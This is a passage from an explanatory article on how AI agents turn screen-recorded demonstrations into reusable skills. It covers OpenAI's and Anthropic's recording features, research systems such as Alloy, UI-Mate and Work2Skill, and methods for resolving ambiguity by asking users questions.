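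To run the skill, the user starts a new conversation and supplies whatever is different this time, such as the file to upload or the dates for a report. Codex reads the skill as background and works with whatever tools it has instead of replaying the recorded clicks, so it may use a plugin for something the user did with the mouse. It should have little trouble if a window has moved, which could make a recorded macro fail.

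Codex has to judge which parts of the recording will change next time. The documentation gives no rule for this, but OpenAI advises users to state their goal and name the inputs that might vary before they start. It also advises them to add any "hidden preferences" afterwards, such as naming conventions or how to make a particular decision. OpenAI recommends keeping the demonstration complete and stopping before any unrelated cleanup, which are two of the old felicity conditions.

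*AppAgent-Claw* (2026) describes a stricter approach. The software suggests which pieces of typed text might change, and a reviewer, either a person or another agent, confirms which ones can change safely. The recorded sequence of actions stays fixed, which leaves fewer ways to interpret the recording but rules out procedures whose steps depend on the situation.

### What one line of a skill can mean

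To show what these files look like, Vaughan wrote a sample skill for filing expense reports. One of its steps is to enter a title in the format "{month}-{team}-expenses", where the braces mark the parts that change. The format is a data description, like the ones SmallStar's users chose from a sheet.

Suppose Codex had written that line after watching someone on a design team title a report "june-design-expenses". The person had bought design software in June and filed the report the same month. In August, they file a report for printing costs from July. At least four readings of the original title are possible:

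| Reading of the title | Title of the next report |
|---|---|
| Month of the purchase, then the team | july-design-expenses |
| Month of filing, then the team | august-design-expenses |
| Month of the purchase, then what the user bought | july-printing-expenses |
| The same title every time | june-design-expenses |

The line in the skill rules out the last two readings but not the first two, because "month" could mean either month. A FlashFill program would have to specify one of them, but an English sentence can leave this open, so the agent has to choose a reading each time it runs the skill, and it might not always choose the same one.

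### Claude's version, with a microphone

Anthropic offers a similar feature in its Claude app for Mac. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user can record for about ten minutes, and Claude receives a video of the screen along with the user's clicks, typing and voice. Anthropic suggests narrating the task, because the screen can't show why the user skips a step or how they choose between two options.

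Turvy's users gave this kind of hint and seldom volunteered which features mattered. A commenter on OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* similarly said that people narrating their actions often just say they click here and then there.

Claude shows the finished skill on a card with buttons to save or dismiss it, but the user has to expand a section of the card to read the instructions. This makes it easier to save a skill unread than to check it, which is worrying given how readily Peridot's users said yes.

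If the recording overlaps with a skill the user already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead of creating a new one. A second recording could therefore correct a bad guess from the first. For example, a recording of the August report would show which month belongs in the title. But Anthropic keeps only a set of screenshots from each recording, and the skill format doesn't call for a list of rejected readings. SMARTedit kept every reading that still fit the examples and could switch to another one immediately. Claude has to detect that the new title conflicts with the old instruction and work out a replacement.

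Even a skill with the correct steps may fail to complete the task. The Rundown AI, which publishes guides to AI tools, recorded someone uploading a large video to YouTube in the Safari browser. Claude learned the steps, but the saved skill couldn't complete the upload because Safari didn't support the browser actions Claude needed, and Claude's route through Chrome couldn't handle such a large file.

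### Alloy, which turns actions into a graph

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension modeled on older research in programming by demonstration. One of its designers, Toby Jia-Jun Li, had earlier developed SUGILITE. Alloy is meant for tasks where people care how the agent does the work, such as planning a trip, and may struggle to explain their preferences in a prompt.

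In their example, a user called Alice is comparing phones. She searches for "iPhone 17 Pro", reads the specifications and price on Apple's website, and then searches for reviews on Reddit. Alloy turns this into a workflow in several stages:

1. The extension records clicks, selected and typed text, submitted forms and page visits, with details of the page elements involved. It ignores clicks on blank areas and waits for the user to finish typing before it records the text.
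2. One language model extracts the user's goal, interests and constraints. Another groups the events into actions and phases, such as "search" or "checkout". Both have instructions to keep every name, date and other value exactly as it appeared.
3. A third model combines their work into a graph. Each node is a subtask with its own written prompt, which covers its purpose, inputs, outputs and steps, and what to do if something is missing. Arrows show which subtasks have to wait for others.
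4. When the user runs the workflow, a separate agent carries out each subtask.

The graph appears beside the web page and changes as the user works. Users can add, delete or reconnect nodes, rewrite a node's prompt, or record one subtask again. They edit whole subtasks, such as gathering reviews, rather than individual clicks.

Alloy has arranged the six nodes in Alice's graph so that the agent looks for reviews only after it has found the specifications, because she worked in that order. But neither job depends on the other, so she changes the arrows to let both jobs run at the same time. A person working alone has to do things in some order, and one demonstration can't show whether the order matters.

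### Changing the task with a sentence

Alice can now adapt the workflow by typing that she wants to search for the Huawei Mate 60 Pro instead of the iPhone. One model replaces the specific values in the saved workflow with placeholders, such as SEARCH_TERM_PRODUCT_NAME, and adds a short description of each. Another model fills in the placeholders to suit the new request.

Alloy therefore waits until the user asks for a change to decide what can vary. Peridot had to compare two rows of a drawing to tell constants from variables, but Alloy can identify one of the variables from Alice's sentence.

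The model has to infer the others. Alice visited Apple's website and Reddit. For a Huawei phone, the agent should go to Huawei's website but still look for reviews on Reddit. This distinction appears in neither the recording nor Alice's sentence. A language model can make it because it already has the information that Apple makes the iPhone and that people discuss all kinds of phones on Reddit. Eager's number sequences and alphabetical lists contained no such information.

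Adaptation may also lose some of what the user demonstrated. In a prompt included in an appendix, Li and colleagues instruct the model that fills in the placeholders to leave out detailed steps and write a general description of the task. If Alice always checks the price before the specifications, the version adapted for a Huawei phone might leave out that order, even though Alloy is meant to preserve such preferences.

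Alloy also has no set iteration. Alice has to type a new sentence for each phone, because the workflows can't contain loops or conditions.

### Twelve people and three ways to make a workflow

Li and colleagues tested Alloy with 12 people aged 20 to 24, nearly all of whom had used web agents before. Each person did three tasks, using a different method for each. They demonstrated one task to Alloy, wrote a prompt for a single agent in another, and built a graph by hand in the third. The researchers varied which method went with which task, then counted how often people were satisfied with the result of their first attempt:

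| Task | Alloy | Prompting | Building by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write posts about a trip for two social networks | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Plan a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gather news about US visa policy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All tasks | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

People who weren't satisfied at first typically got a good result within three more attempts, though one person gave up on prompting.

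Participants also rated each method on a seven-point scale. For the two harder tasks, they gave Alloy an average of 6.1 for overall experience, compared with 4.0 for prompting (p = 0.015). They found it easier to create the workflow with Alloy (6.4 against 4.5) and felt more successful (6.1 against 4.6).

The first attempts don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that Alloy captured users' intent better than either alternative. Building by hand did slightly better overall, and Alloy's lead over prompting came entirely from the social media task, which was the easiest. On the two harder tasks, where people rated Alloy much higher, it satisfied them on 5 of 8 first attempts, compared with 6 of 8 for prompting. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but they suggest that people may have liked demonstrating because it took less effort, whether or not it produced better results.

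Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of whether Alloy found the intended procedure, because a result with a mistake the user didn't notice would have counted as a success.

All 12 people adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task within two attempts, for example by changing a trip to Chicago into a trip to New York. They did this only with Alloy, so the study can't compare it with writing a new prompt. The tests used GPT-4o to create the workflows and GPT-4.1 to run them, and current models are far more capable.

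Users could see some of Alloy's misreadings in the graph, such as subtasks placed in sequence that they wanted to run in parallel. Other misreadings appeared only in the results. In one case, the agent used the wrong departure information for a trip, and the user then corrected the node's prompt. In the worst cases, users had to repair broken connections and add new subtasks.

Only two of the 12 people noticed that the graph kept changing during their demonstrations, although most wanted more control over how Alloy created it. The graph was in a side panel, and people were busy with the web page. Eager instead displayed its guess on the object the user was about to click, where the user was already looking.

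### Keeping the user's corrections separate

Once a user has corrected a line of a skill, the file may contain both the user's own rules and the model's guesses, with nothing to tell them apart. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026) describes a desktop agent that avoids this problem. A recorder saves the user's input and a video of the screen, then extracts one frame at each action and another just afterwards. In the next stage, Demo2Workflow, a model that can interpret images describes each action and groups the actions into named subtasks. The user can then revise the text.

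UI-Mate stores these revisions separately from the model's text, so neither overwrites the other, and the model can't undo the user's corrections if it processes the recording again. Metamouse, by contrast, sometimes reclassified a touch that the user had already marked as incidental. The Tencent team reports no test of how much storing the revisions separately helps.

When UI-Mate runs a workflow, it receives a checklist of all the subtasks but detailed steps only for the current one. If the steps conflict with what is on the screen, it is trained to favor the screen.

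One of the team's tests shows how a demonstration can settle which object a user means. The task was to specify which bullet a video game character should fire. Without a demonstration, the agent chose the right bullet but attached it to one copy of the character in one level of the game. In the demonstration, someone opened the character's reusable template and made the change there. When given this demonstration, the agent changed the template instead.

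The Tencent team tested UI-Mate on 30 tasks chosen because it had failed them without guidance. A demonstration of the same task raised its average score from 40% to 66%, but UI-Mate did worse on four of the tasks. The team suggests this may happen when the agent misapplies a demonstrated procedure or the procedure conflicts with the current screen.

### Where the preference comes from now

Myers could list Peridot's rules in order, explain why one question came before another, and add a rule when a user needed it. These newer systems choose among possible readings of a demonstration mostly by using the general knowledge that a language model acquired in training. That knowledge lets them cover far more kinds of work. Cypher wrote thousands of lines of code for HyperCard alone, whereas OpenAI doesn't have to tell Codex how a particular parking website works. However, nobody can list the model's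 preferences and check them.

Developers can put some of their preferences into written instructions. The instructions in *Work2Skill* (2026), for instance, tell the model to describe stable decisions and leave out details specific to one recording. The model still has to judge whether "design" in the title of an expense report is a stable decision or such a detail.

Alloy's instructions leave a similar gap. Their example of good output lists "select cheapest flight" as one of the user's actions, but a recording of someone clicking on a flight may fit "the first flight" or "the earliest flight" just as well. APPINITE asked users for their reasons because of this ambiguity. Alloy's instructions don't give the model a rule for choosing between these readings or tell it to ask the user. "Cheapest" is a reasonable guess because many people want the cheapest flight.

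Guessing what most people want works less well for unusual habits, which are often why people record a task. Suppose a user's company files every cost of a business trip under "Travel", including meals. The user records themselves filing a taxi receipt under "Travel", and the skill tells the agent to choose the category that fits the expense. This instruction agrees with the recording and with how many companies work, but when the user later submits a dinner receipt from a business trip, the agent files it under "Meals".

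A developer who finds such a mistake in a system like Peridot can look for the rule that caused it. With a language model, they can add an instruction or test the model on more recordings, but they can't be sure which of its other guesses will change.

### Can users see the ambiguity?

OpenAI describes the result of a recording as an "inspectable, editable skill". This improves on SMARTedit, whose users had to give more examples to change a font size. A user can open the expense skill and replace "month" with "month of the purchase", or add a branch that the recording didn't contain, such as asking for approval if the total is over $500.

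But users have to know that something needs changing. The skill contains the interpretation the model chose and doesn't show which lines were obvious and which were uncertain. The user is likely to check each line against their memory of what they did, and a wrong interpretation will pass this check because it fits the demonstration. A vague line can pass even more easily, since someone who has always used the month of the purchase will probably take "month" to mean that.

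A skill file doesn't show users the alternatives, as SmallStar's description sheets did, or ask them questions, as FlashProg did when its candidate programs disagreed on some of the data.

A language model could generate similar questions. After drafting the expense skill, it could prompt the user to choose whether a report filed in August for July's costs should begin with "july" or "august". Answering that would be easier than checking the whole file. The model would first have to identify both readings, though, and it may miss one if the other seems much more natural.

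Users can also ask for a preview. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you* suggests a prompt for sorting downloaded files that requires the skill to show each proposed name and destination before moving anything. The article also recommends keeping the first few runs small. A preview of the expense report would show the title "august-design-expenses", which the user could see was wrong. But if they had filed July's costs in July, both readings would have produced the same title, and the user wouldn't have noticed the mistake until the first late report.

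## Work2Skill and other tests of whether a learned procedure carries over

The mistake in the expense report appeared only when the user filed in a different month. Likewise, a test can reveal that an agent misread the demonstration only if the agent's task differs from the demonstrated one, and in many tests it doesn't. In *UI-Mate*, for example, a demonstration raised the share of office tasks that the agent fully completed from 17.2% to 35.4%, but each of the 33 demonstrations showed the same task the agent then had to do. The Tencent team also recorded people doing 45 related but different tasks, but left a systematic test of those for later.

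Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutions released *Work2Skill* in October 2026. It tests skills written from one task on a changed version of that task.

### Going back to the recording

The Work2Skill team collected about eight and a half hours of people doing desktop tasks, in 350 recordings. Each recording includes a video of the screen, a log of mouse and keyboard input, and, where the application supplies it, the name of the button or field the person used. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. MyPCBench supplied 64 everyday jobs, such as booking a flight or working on a tax return, and OSWorld supplied the other 286, which are more general. The team discarded recordings in which the person left out an important step or ended with the wrong result, so these demonstrations are better than many users would give.

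An agent then writes a skill from each recording:

1. It reads the written task that the person was working on.
2. It looks through the log and at images of the beginning, the important steps and the end.
3. If a click is unclear, it can open that frame to identify the control, then a later frame to find out what the click did.
4. It drafts the skill, and goes back to the recording if the draft exposes a gap.
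5. It reads the finished skill, and a program checks the format. The program doesn't check whether the skill is correct, and nobody runs it at this stage.

When the agent leaves out details specific to one recording, it must keep formulas, thresholds and rules for choosing between items. If a question can't be answered from the recording, the agent's instructions require it to either write a check that can be made on the screen when the skill runs or state the limitation in the skill.

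For the expense report, this rule might produce a line such as "look at earlier reports to see whether the title uses the month of purchase or of filing". But the agent has to notice that "month" has two meanings before it can apply the rule. Work2Skill does not report how often the agent noticed such ambiguities or how many it missed.

### The same skills on changed tasks

The team wrote a changed version of each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, with different names, numbers or conditions, and reused the original skills without revising them. Three of the pairs are:

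| Recorded task | Changed task |
|---|---|
| Book a flight to New York next Friday evening, with a seat on the left | Book a flight to Philadelphia next Tuesday morning, with a seat on the right |
| Choose the three largest holdings by number of shares | Choose the two smallest |
| Take an unfinished tax return as far as the review step | Report the details of a return already filed, without changing anything |

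In the second pair, a skill with "three largest" fixed in its procedure could lead the agent to the wrong holdings.

For comparison, the team also gave agents guidance that two earlier methods had produced from the same recordings. One method, from Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ShowUI-Aloha*, describes a recording action by action. The other, Demo2Tutorial, turns it into a software tutorial. The scores on the changed tasks, out of 100 and with credit for partial success, were:

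| Model | No guidance | Work2Skill | ShowUI-Aloha | Demo2Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.45 | 81.75 | 75.50 | 73.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.30 | 87.23 | 82.66 | 81.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.94 | 51.58 | 41.19 | 46.92 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.80 | 36.25 | 31.97 | 30.66 |

With Work2Skill, GPT-5.5 fully completed 30 of the 64 tasks instead of 24, and Opus 4.8 completed 35 instead of 29. Two earlier methods, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, lowered Opus 4.8's score. They may do better in their original form, because the team gave the models ShowUI-Aloha's descriptions of actions without the reasons for them and removed the pictures from Demo2Tutorial's tutorials.

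Most of the benefit carried over to the changed tasks. With the skills, GPT-5.5 gained 10.54 points on the recorded tasks and 8.30 on the changed ones, while Opus 4.8 gained 4.67 and 3.93. The skills therefore seem to have contained a good deal of general knowledge about each application, not just the details of one task.

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then. Opus 4.8, the strongest of the four models, gained the least, so newer models might gain even less. However, the other three gained about the same amount despite very different starting scores.

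The agents in this test also had the task in writing. One agent read it before interpreting the recording, and the agent that later used the skill received the new task with a note that the new task took priority. In the flight example, the new destination, day and seat came from the written request. Neither agent had to work out from the clicks alone why the person had picked a particular flight.

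The agent receives its goal in words, so the test is much easier than the problem SmallStar or Eager had to solve. It measures how well the agent applies a demonstrated procedure to that goal. It provides little evidence about habits the user never mentions, such as filing meals from a business trip under "Travel".

### What the recording contributes

The team also removed parts of the evidence to find out which ones mattered, using GPT-5.5 on the original 64 tasks. The average score was 85.27 with all the evidence. Removing the still images, the names of the controls or the keyboard log lowered it by 5 to 11 points.

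Removing the still images lowered the score the most, to 74.64, almost the same as GPT-5.5's score with no skill (74.73), even though the agent could still take frames from the video. A plain list of actions with the names of the controls worked better than the video alone. Macro recorders that stored only coordinates lacked those names.

The model that interpreted the recordings also affected the score. GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 with skills it had written itself, but 75.81 with skills that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B had written from the same recordings.

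### A table for ten

One task was to book a restaurant called Cotogna for ten people next Friday. Before confirming, the agent had to look up three other restaurants in the Scranton area in case Cotogna was full, and save the top two as favorites. It then had to confirm the booking with a note that it was for an after-party.

With guidance from either of the earlier methods, GPT-5.5 made the booking but didn't finish the work on the other restaurants, and scored 55 out of 100. With a skill from Work2Skill, it scored 100.

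The written task already included a request for the other restaurants, so the agent didn't need a recording to learn that the user wanted them. The skill helped it keep track of the job by putting the search for alternatives before the final confirmation and including a reminder to recheck the date and party size, which the search page might reset.

The team's published skill for this task also settles some ambiguities. "The top two" could mean the two with the highest ratings, the first two in the site's usual order, or the two the person liked best. The skill has the agent sort by rating unless the task specifies another order. The task doesn't give a time, so the agent keeps the site's default. If that time isn't available, the agent must not accept another unless the task allows it. This is the kind of conditional check required by the instructions.

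The skill is less consistent about Scranton. It lists the area among the details that can change, but some later steps still refer to "Scranton-area results". A user who wanted a table in Philadelphia would have to rely on the agent to ignore those words.

### Loose guides and exact paths

ShowUI-Aloha treats a demonstration as a loose guide. It marks each click with a red cross on a screenshot, and a model writes four notes about the action: what was on the screen, why the user probably acted, what they did, and what should happen next. When the agent does a task, it consults these notes but plans each step from the current screen. The model guesses the reason for each action, and the agent receives that guess in the same form as the facts about what the user clicked.

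Zhang and colleagues tested this on 361 tasks based on OSWorld. For each one, a person demonstrated a modified version of the task, and the agent then attempted the original. It completed 217, or 60.1%. In a separate comparison on 30 tasks, it succeeded on 63.3% with a demonstration and 36.7% without one. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

The demonstrations could be far simpler than the tasks. In one original task, the agent had to copy every file with a name ending in "failed.ipynb" to another folder while preserving the arrangement of subfolders. The person demonstrated copying a single file called "pikachu" from one folder to another. The recording had no naming pattern, no loop and no subfolders to preserve, so the demonstration could only help the agent with the mechanics of copying files, and the whole rule had to come from the written task.

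Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Agent*, take the opposite approach and have the agent follow the user's exact path. A model writes one instruction for each recorded action, and the agent carries them out in order. The agent checks that each step worked by comparing the screen before and after. If a step failed, the agent tries to return to the earlier state and retry it.

They argue that a user's route may matter for reasons the agent has no access to. For example, someone may always order from Amazon in Firefox because their login details are saved there. An agent that takes the most common route might open a different browser and get stuck, while one that copies the user's route will succeed even without that information.

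Copying preserves accidents just as faithfully, as SmallStar's default descriptions did.

Instruction Agent completed 12 of 20 tasks that three leading agents had all failed, and 8 when it could not check and retry its steps. Each demonstration showed the same task that the agent had to do, so the result is good evidence that the agent could follow the demonstrated steps, but no evidence about whether those steps would work for a different task.

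### Grouping the same actions

Henry Lieberman, who designed Tinker, has returned to demonstrations with a test of how software should present them to an agent. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 85 tasks in Google Slides, 42 with precise descriptions and 43 with looser ones, such as "make this slide look more professional".

The agent received either the description alone or the description with a demonstration in one of four formats. All four contained the same actions. One was a flat list, and another put the actions in groups with names such as "Open text box tool". The agent tried each task three times in each format, and passed if it succeeded at least twice:

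| What the agent received | Loosely described tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Description only | 33 of 43 (76.7%) |
| Flat list of actions | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| Flat list with a type label on each action | 37 of 43 (86.0%) |
| Actions in named groups | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |
| Named groups with conditions and marked parameters | 39 of 43 (90.7%) |

The improvement from 33 to 39 is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Demonstrations made little difference on the precisely described tasks, where the pass rate stayed between 85.7% and 88.1%.

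The paper's subtitle is "Hierarchical Structure Beats Flat Action Logs", but the evidence for that is thin. The groups beat the flat list on only two tasks, which were making a title and subtitle consistent and making a slide look professional. The agent passed both every time without a demonstration. With a flat list, it succeeded once in six attempts, and with groups it succeeded in four or five. The groups' advantage therefore came mostly from avoiding failures that the flat list had introduced. The flat list also worked on the six tasks where a demonstration turned failure into success.

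In two of the precise tasks, the demonstrations contained colors or positions that didn't match what the task asked for. The agent typically succeeded on all three attempts without the demonstration and failed on all three with it, whatever the demonstration's format. It had a precise description of the right result but still copied an accidental detail of the example, which is the same error a literal macro recorder makes. Two tasks and one model are weak evidence, and newer models may do better.

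The looser tasks can't reveal errors like this, because Xing and colleagues accepted any reasonable result. For the title and subtitle, the test checked only that both had the same size and weight, so an agent could pass with a style the demonstrator would have disliked.

### Naming what a user is trying to do

*GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can infer people's immediate goals from the screen alone. The researchers recorded 120 sessions, 67.5 hours in total, in which novices said what they were thinking as they worked on open-ended tasks in ten programs, including Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. A model used their comments to draft a description of each person's goal at a given moment, along with three plausible wrong answers. The researchers checked these and kept about 1,300 questions.

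The models received 32 frames from each segment, without sound, and chose among the four answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, answering 71.39% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. It scored 65.44% on a stricter measure, which required a model to prefer the right answer to each wrong one in a separate comparison.

These figures are for models from 2025 or earlier. They may also overstate how well those models would infer a user's intention when writing a skill, because they would have to come up with the intention themselves instead of picking it from a list. The intentions are also small, such as creating a progress bar. A model could recognize that goal and still not know whether the bar should always be 40 pixels wide or a third of the width of the slide.

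The models were much worse at recognizing the kind of activity shown. Given nine possibilities, such as planning, exploring and debugging, none was right more than 45% of the time. They often mistook signs of frustration or debugging for purposeful work. A system that learns from recordings could make the same mistake and treat a user's false start as a step of the procedure.

### Asking which reading is right

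No published experiment appears to compare what happens when a computer-use agent asks about an ambiguous screen recording with what happens when it guesses. The closest tests involve robots and edited photos.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes Socrates, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions when several programs fit the user's example. In the paper's main illustration, Alice wants to blur everyone in her photos except herself. She edits one photo as an example, but in it she is smiling, blonde and furthest to the left, so the edit also fits programs based on any of those features.

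Socrates asks her to imagine a photo of three people. Alice is blonde and smiling but isn't on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left, but isn't blonde. Person Y is blonde, but isn't smiling or on the far left. The readings give different results:

| Reading of Alice's edit | Faces left clear in the imagined photo |
|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and Person X |
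| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone except the person on the far left | Person X |

Alice chooses "Only Alice", and Socrates drops the other three readings. Unlike FlashProg, Socrates can base a question on a photo that Alice doesn't have. She also doesn't have to edit another photo, which could be slow and error-prone if the photo showed a crowd.

To find a good question, Socrates looks for a situation in which many pairs of candidate programs would give different results. It works out what each candidate would do there and sorts the candidates into at most four groups, one for each answer. It measures how useful a question is by the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would remove:

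usefulness = 1 − (size of the largest group ÷ number of candidates)

If 100 candidates fall into groups of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the user's answer might remove only 30, so the usefulness is 0.3. With four groups of 25, any answer removes 75. Socrates balances usefulness against how complicated the question is to read, and a language model puts the question into ordinary English.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on batch photo editing, image search, and transforming two kinds of structured data. Socrates found the intended program every time, while earlier methods that asked users to supply the right output for chosen examples failed on up to 36% of the tasks. People also answered Socrates's questions 38% more accurately.

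These results strongly support asking the user questions, but Socrates starts from a finite list of candidate programs that includes the right one. If the list didn't include it, the questions could lead Alice to a wrong program, as could happen with FlashFill. A language model that drafts a single skill from a recording has no such list.

*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) combines a language model's estimates of which programs are likely with an interactive search for the right one. On a benchmark of recovering programs from examples, this method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than the language model alone and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. Errors in the model's estimates still limited the method's accuracy, and SMARTedit's hand-set weights have the same weakness.

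### Did the user not care, or not notice?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person teaching it always keeps the cup upright, but moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

The researchers describe this with a common model of demonstrations, to which they add a separate measure of attention for each feature:

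P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ is the value of a feature over the whole movement, such as closeness to the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently they attended to it. The demonstrations depend on θ and β only through their product. If that product is zero for the laptop, the robot can't determine whether the person was indifferent (θ = 0) or distracted (β = 0), and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

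The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose the cup tilts by 2, 3 and 2 degrees in three demonstrations, while the arm passes 10, 35 and 60 centimeters from the laptop. The consistent tilt looks deliberate, but the robot can't tell whether the distance matters. It tells the person it is uncertain how to handle the distance and asks them to demonstrate the task again with that in mind. If the distance still varies, the person probably doesn't care about it.

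In simulation and in a study with a real robot, the robot learned what people wanted better when it asked these questions than when it asked about features chosen at random or just collected more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after hearing which feature was in doubt than after only watching the robot.

This method needs several demonstrations, because a single one has no variation to measure. Even with several, if the laptop happened to be at the far end of the table every time, the distance would hardly vary, and the robot might conclude that the person was keeping it constant on purpose.

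*Masked IRL* (2025) describes a robot that resolves such doubts with a language model instead of asking the user. The user's words indicate which features of a demonstration matter, and the demonstration helps interpret vague words. For example, "stay away" could refer to the laptop, the table or a person. If the arm had passed close to the table but well clear of the laptop and the person, the robot could rule out the table but would still have to guess between the other two.
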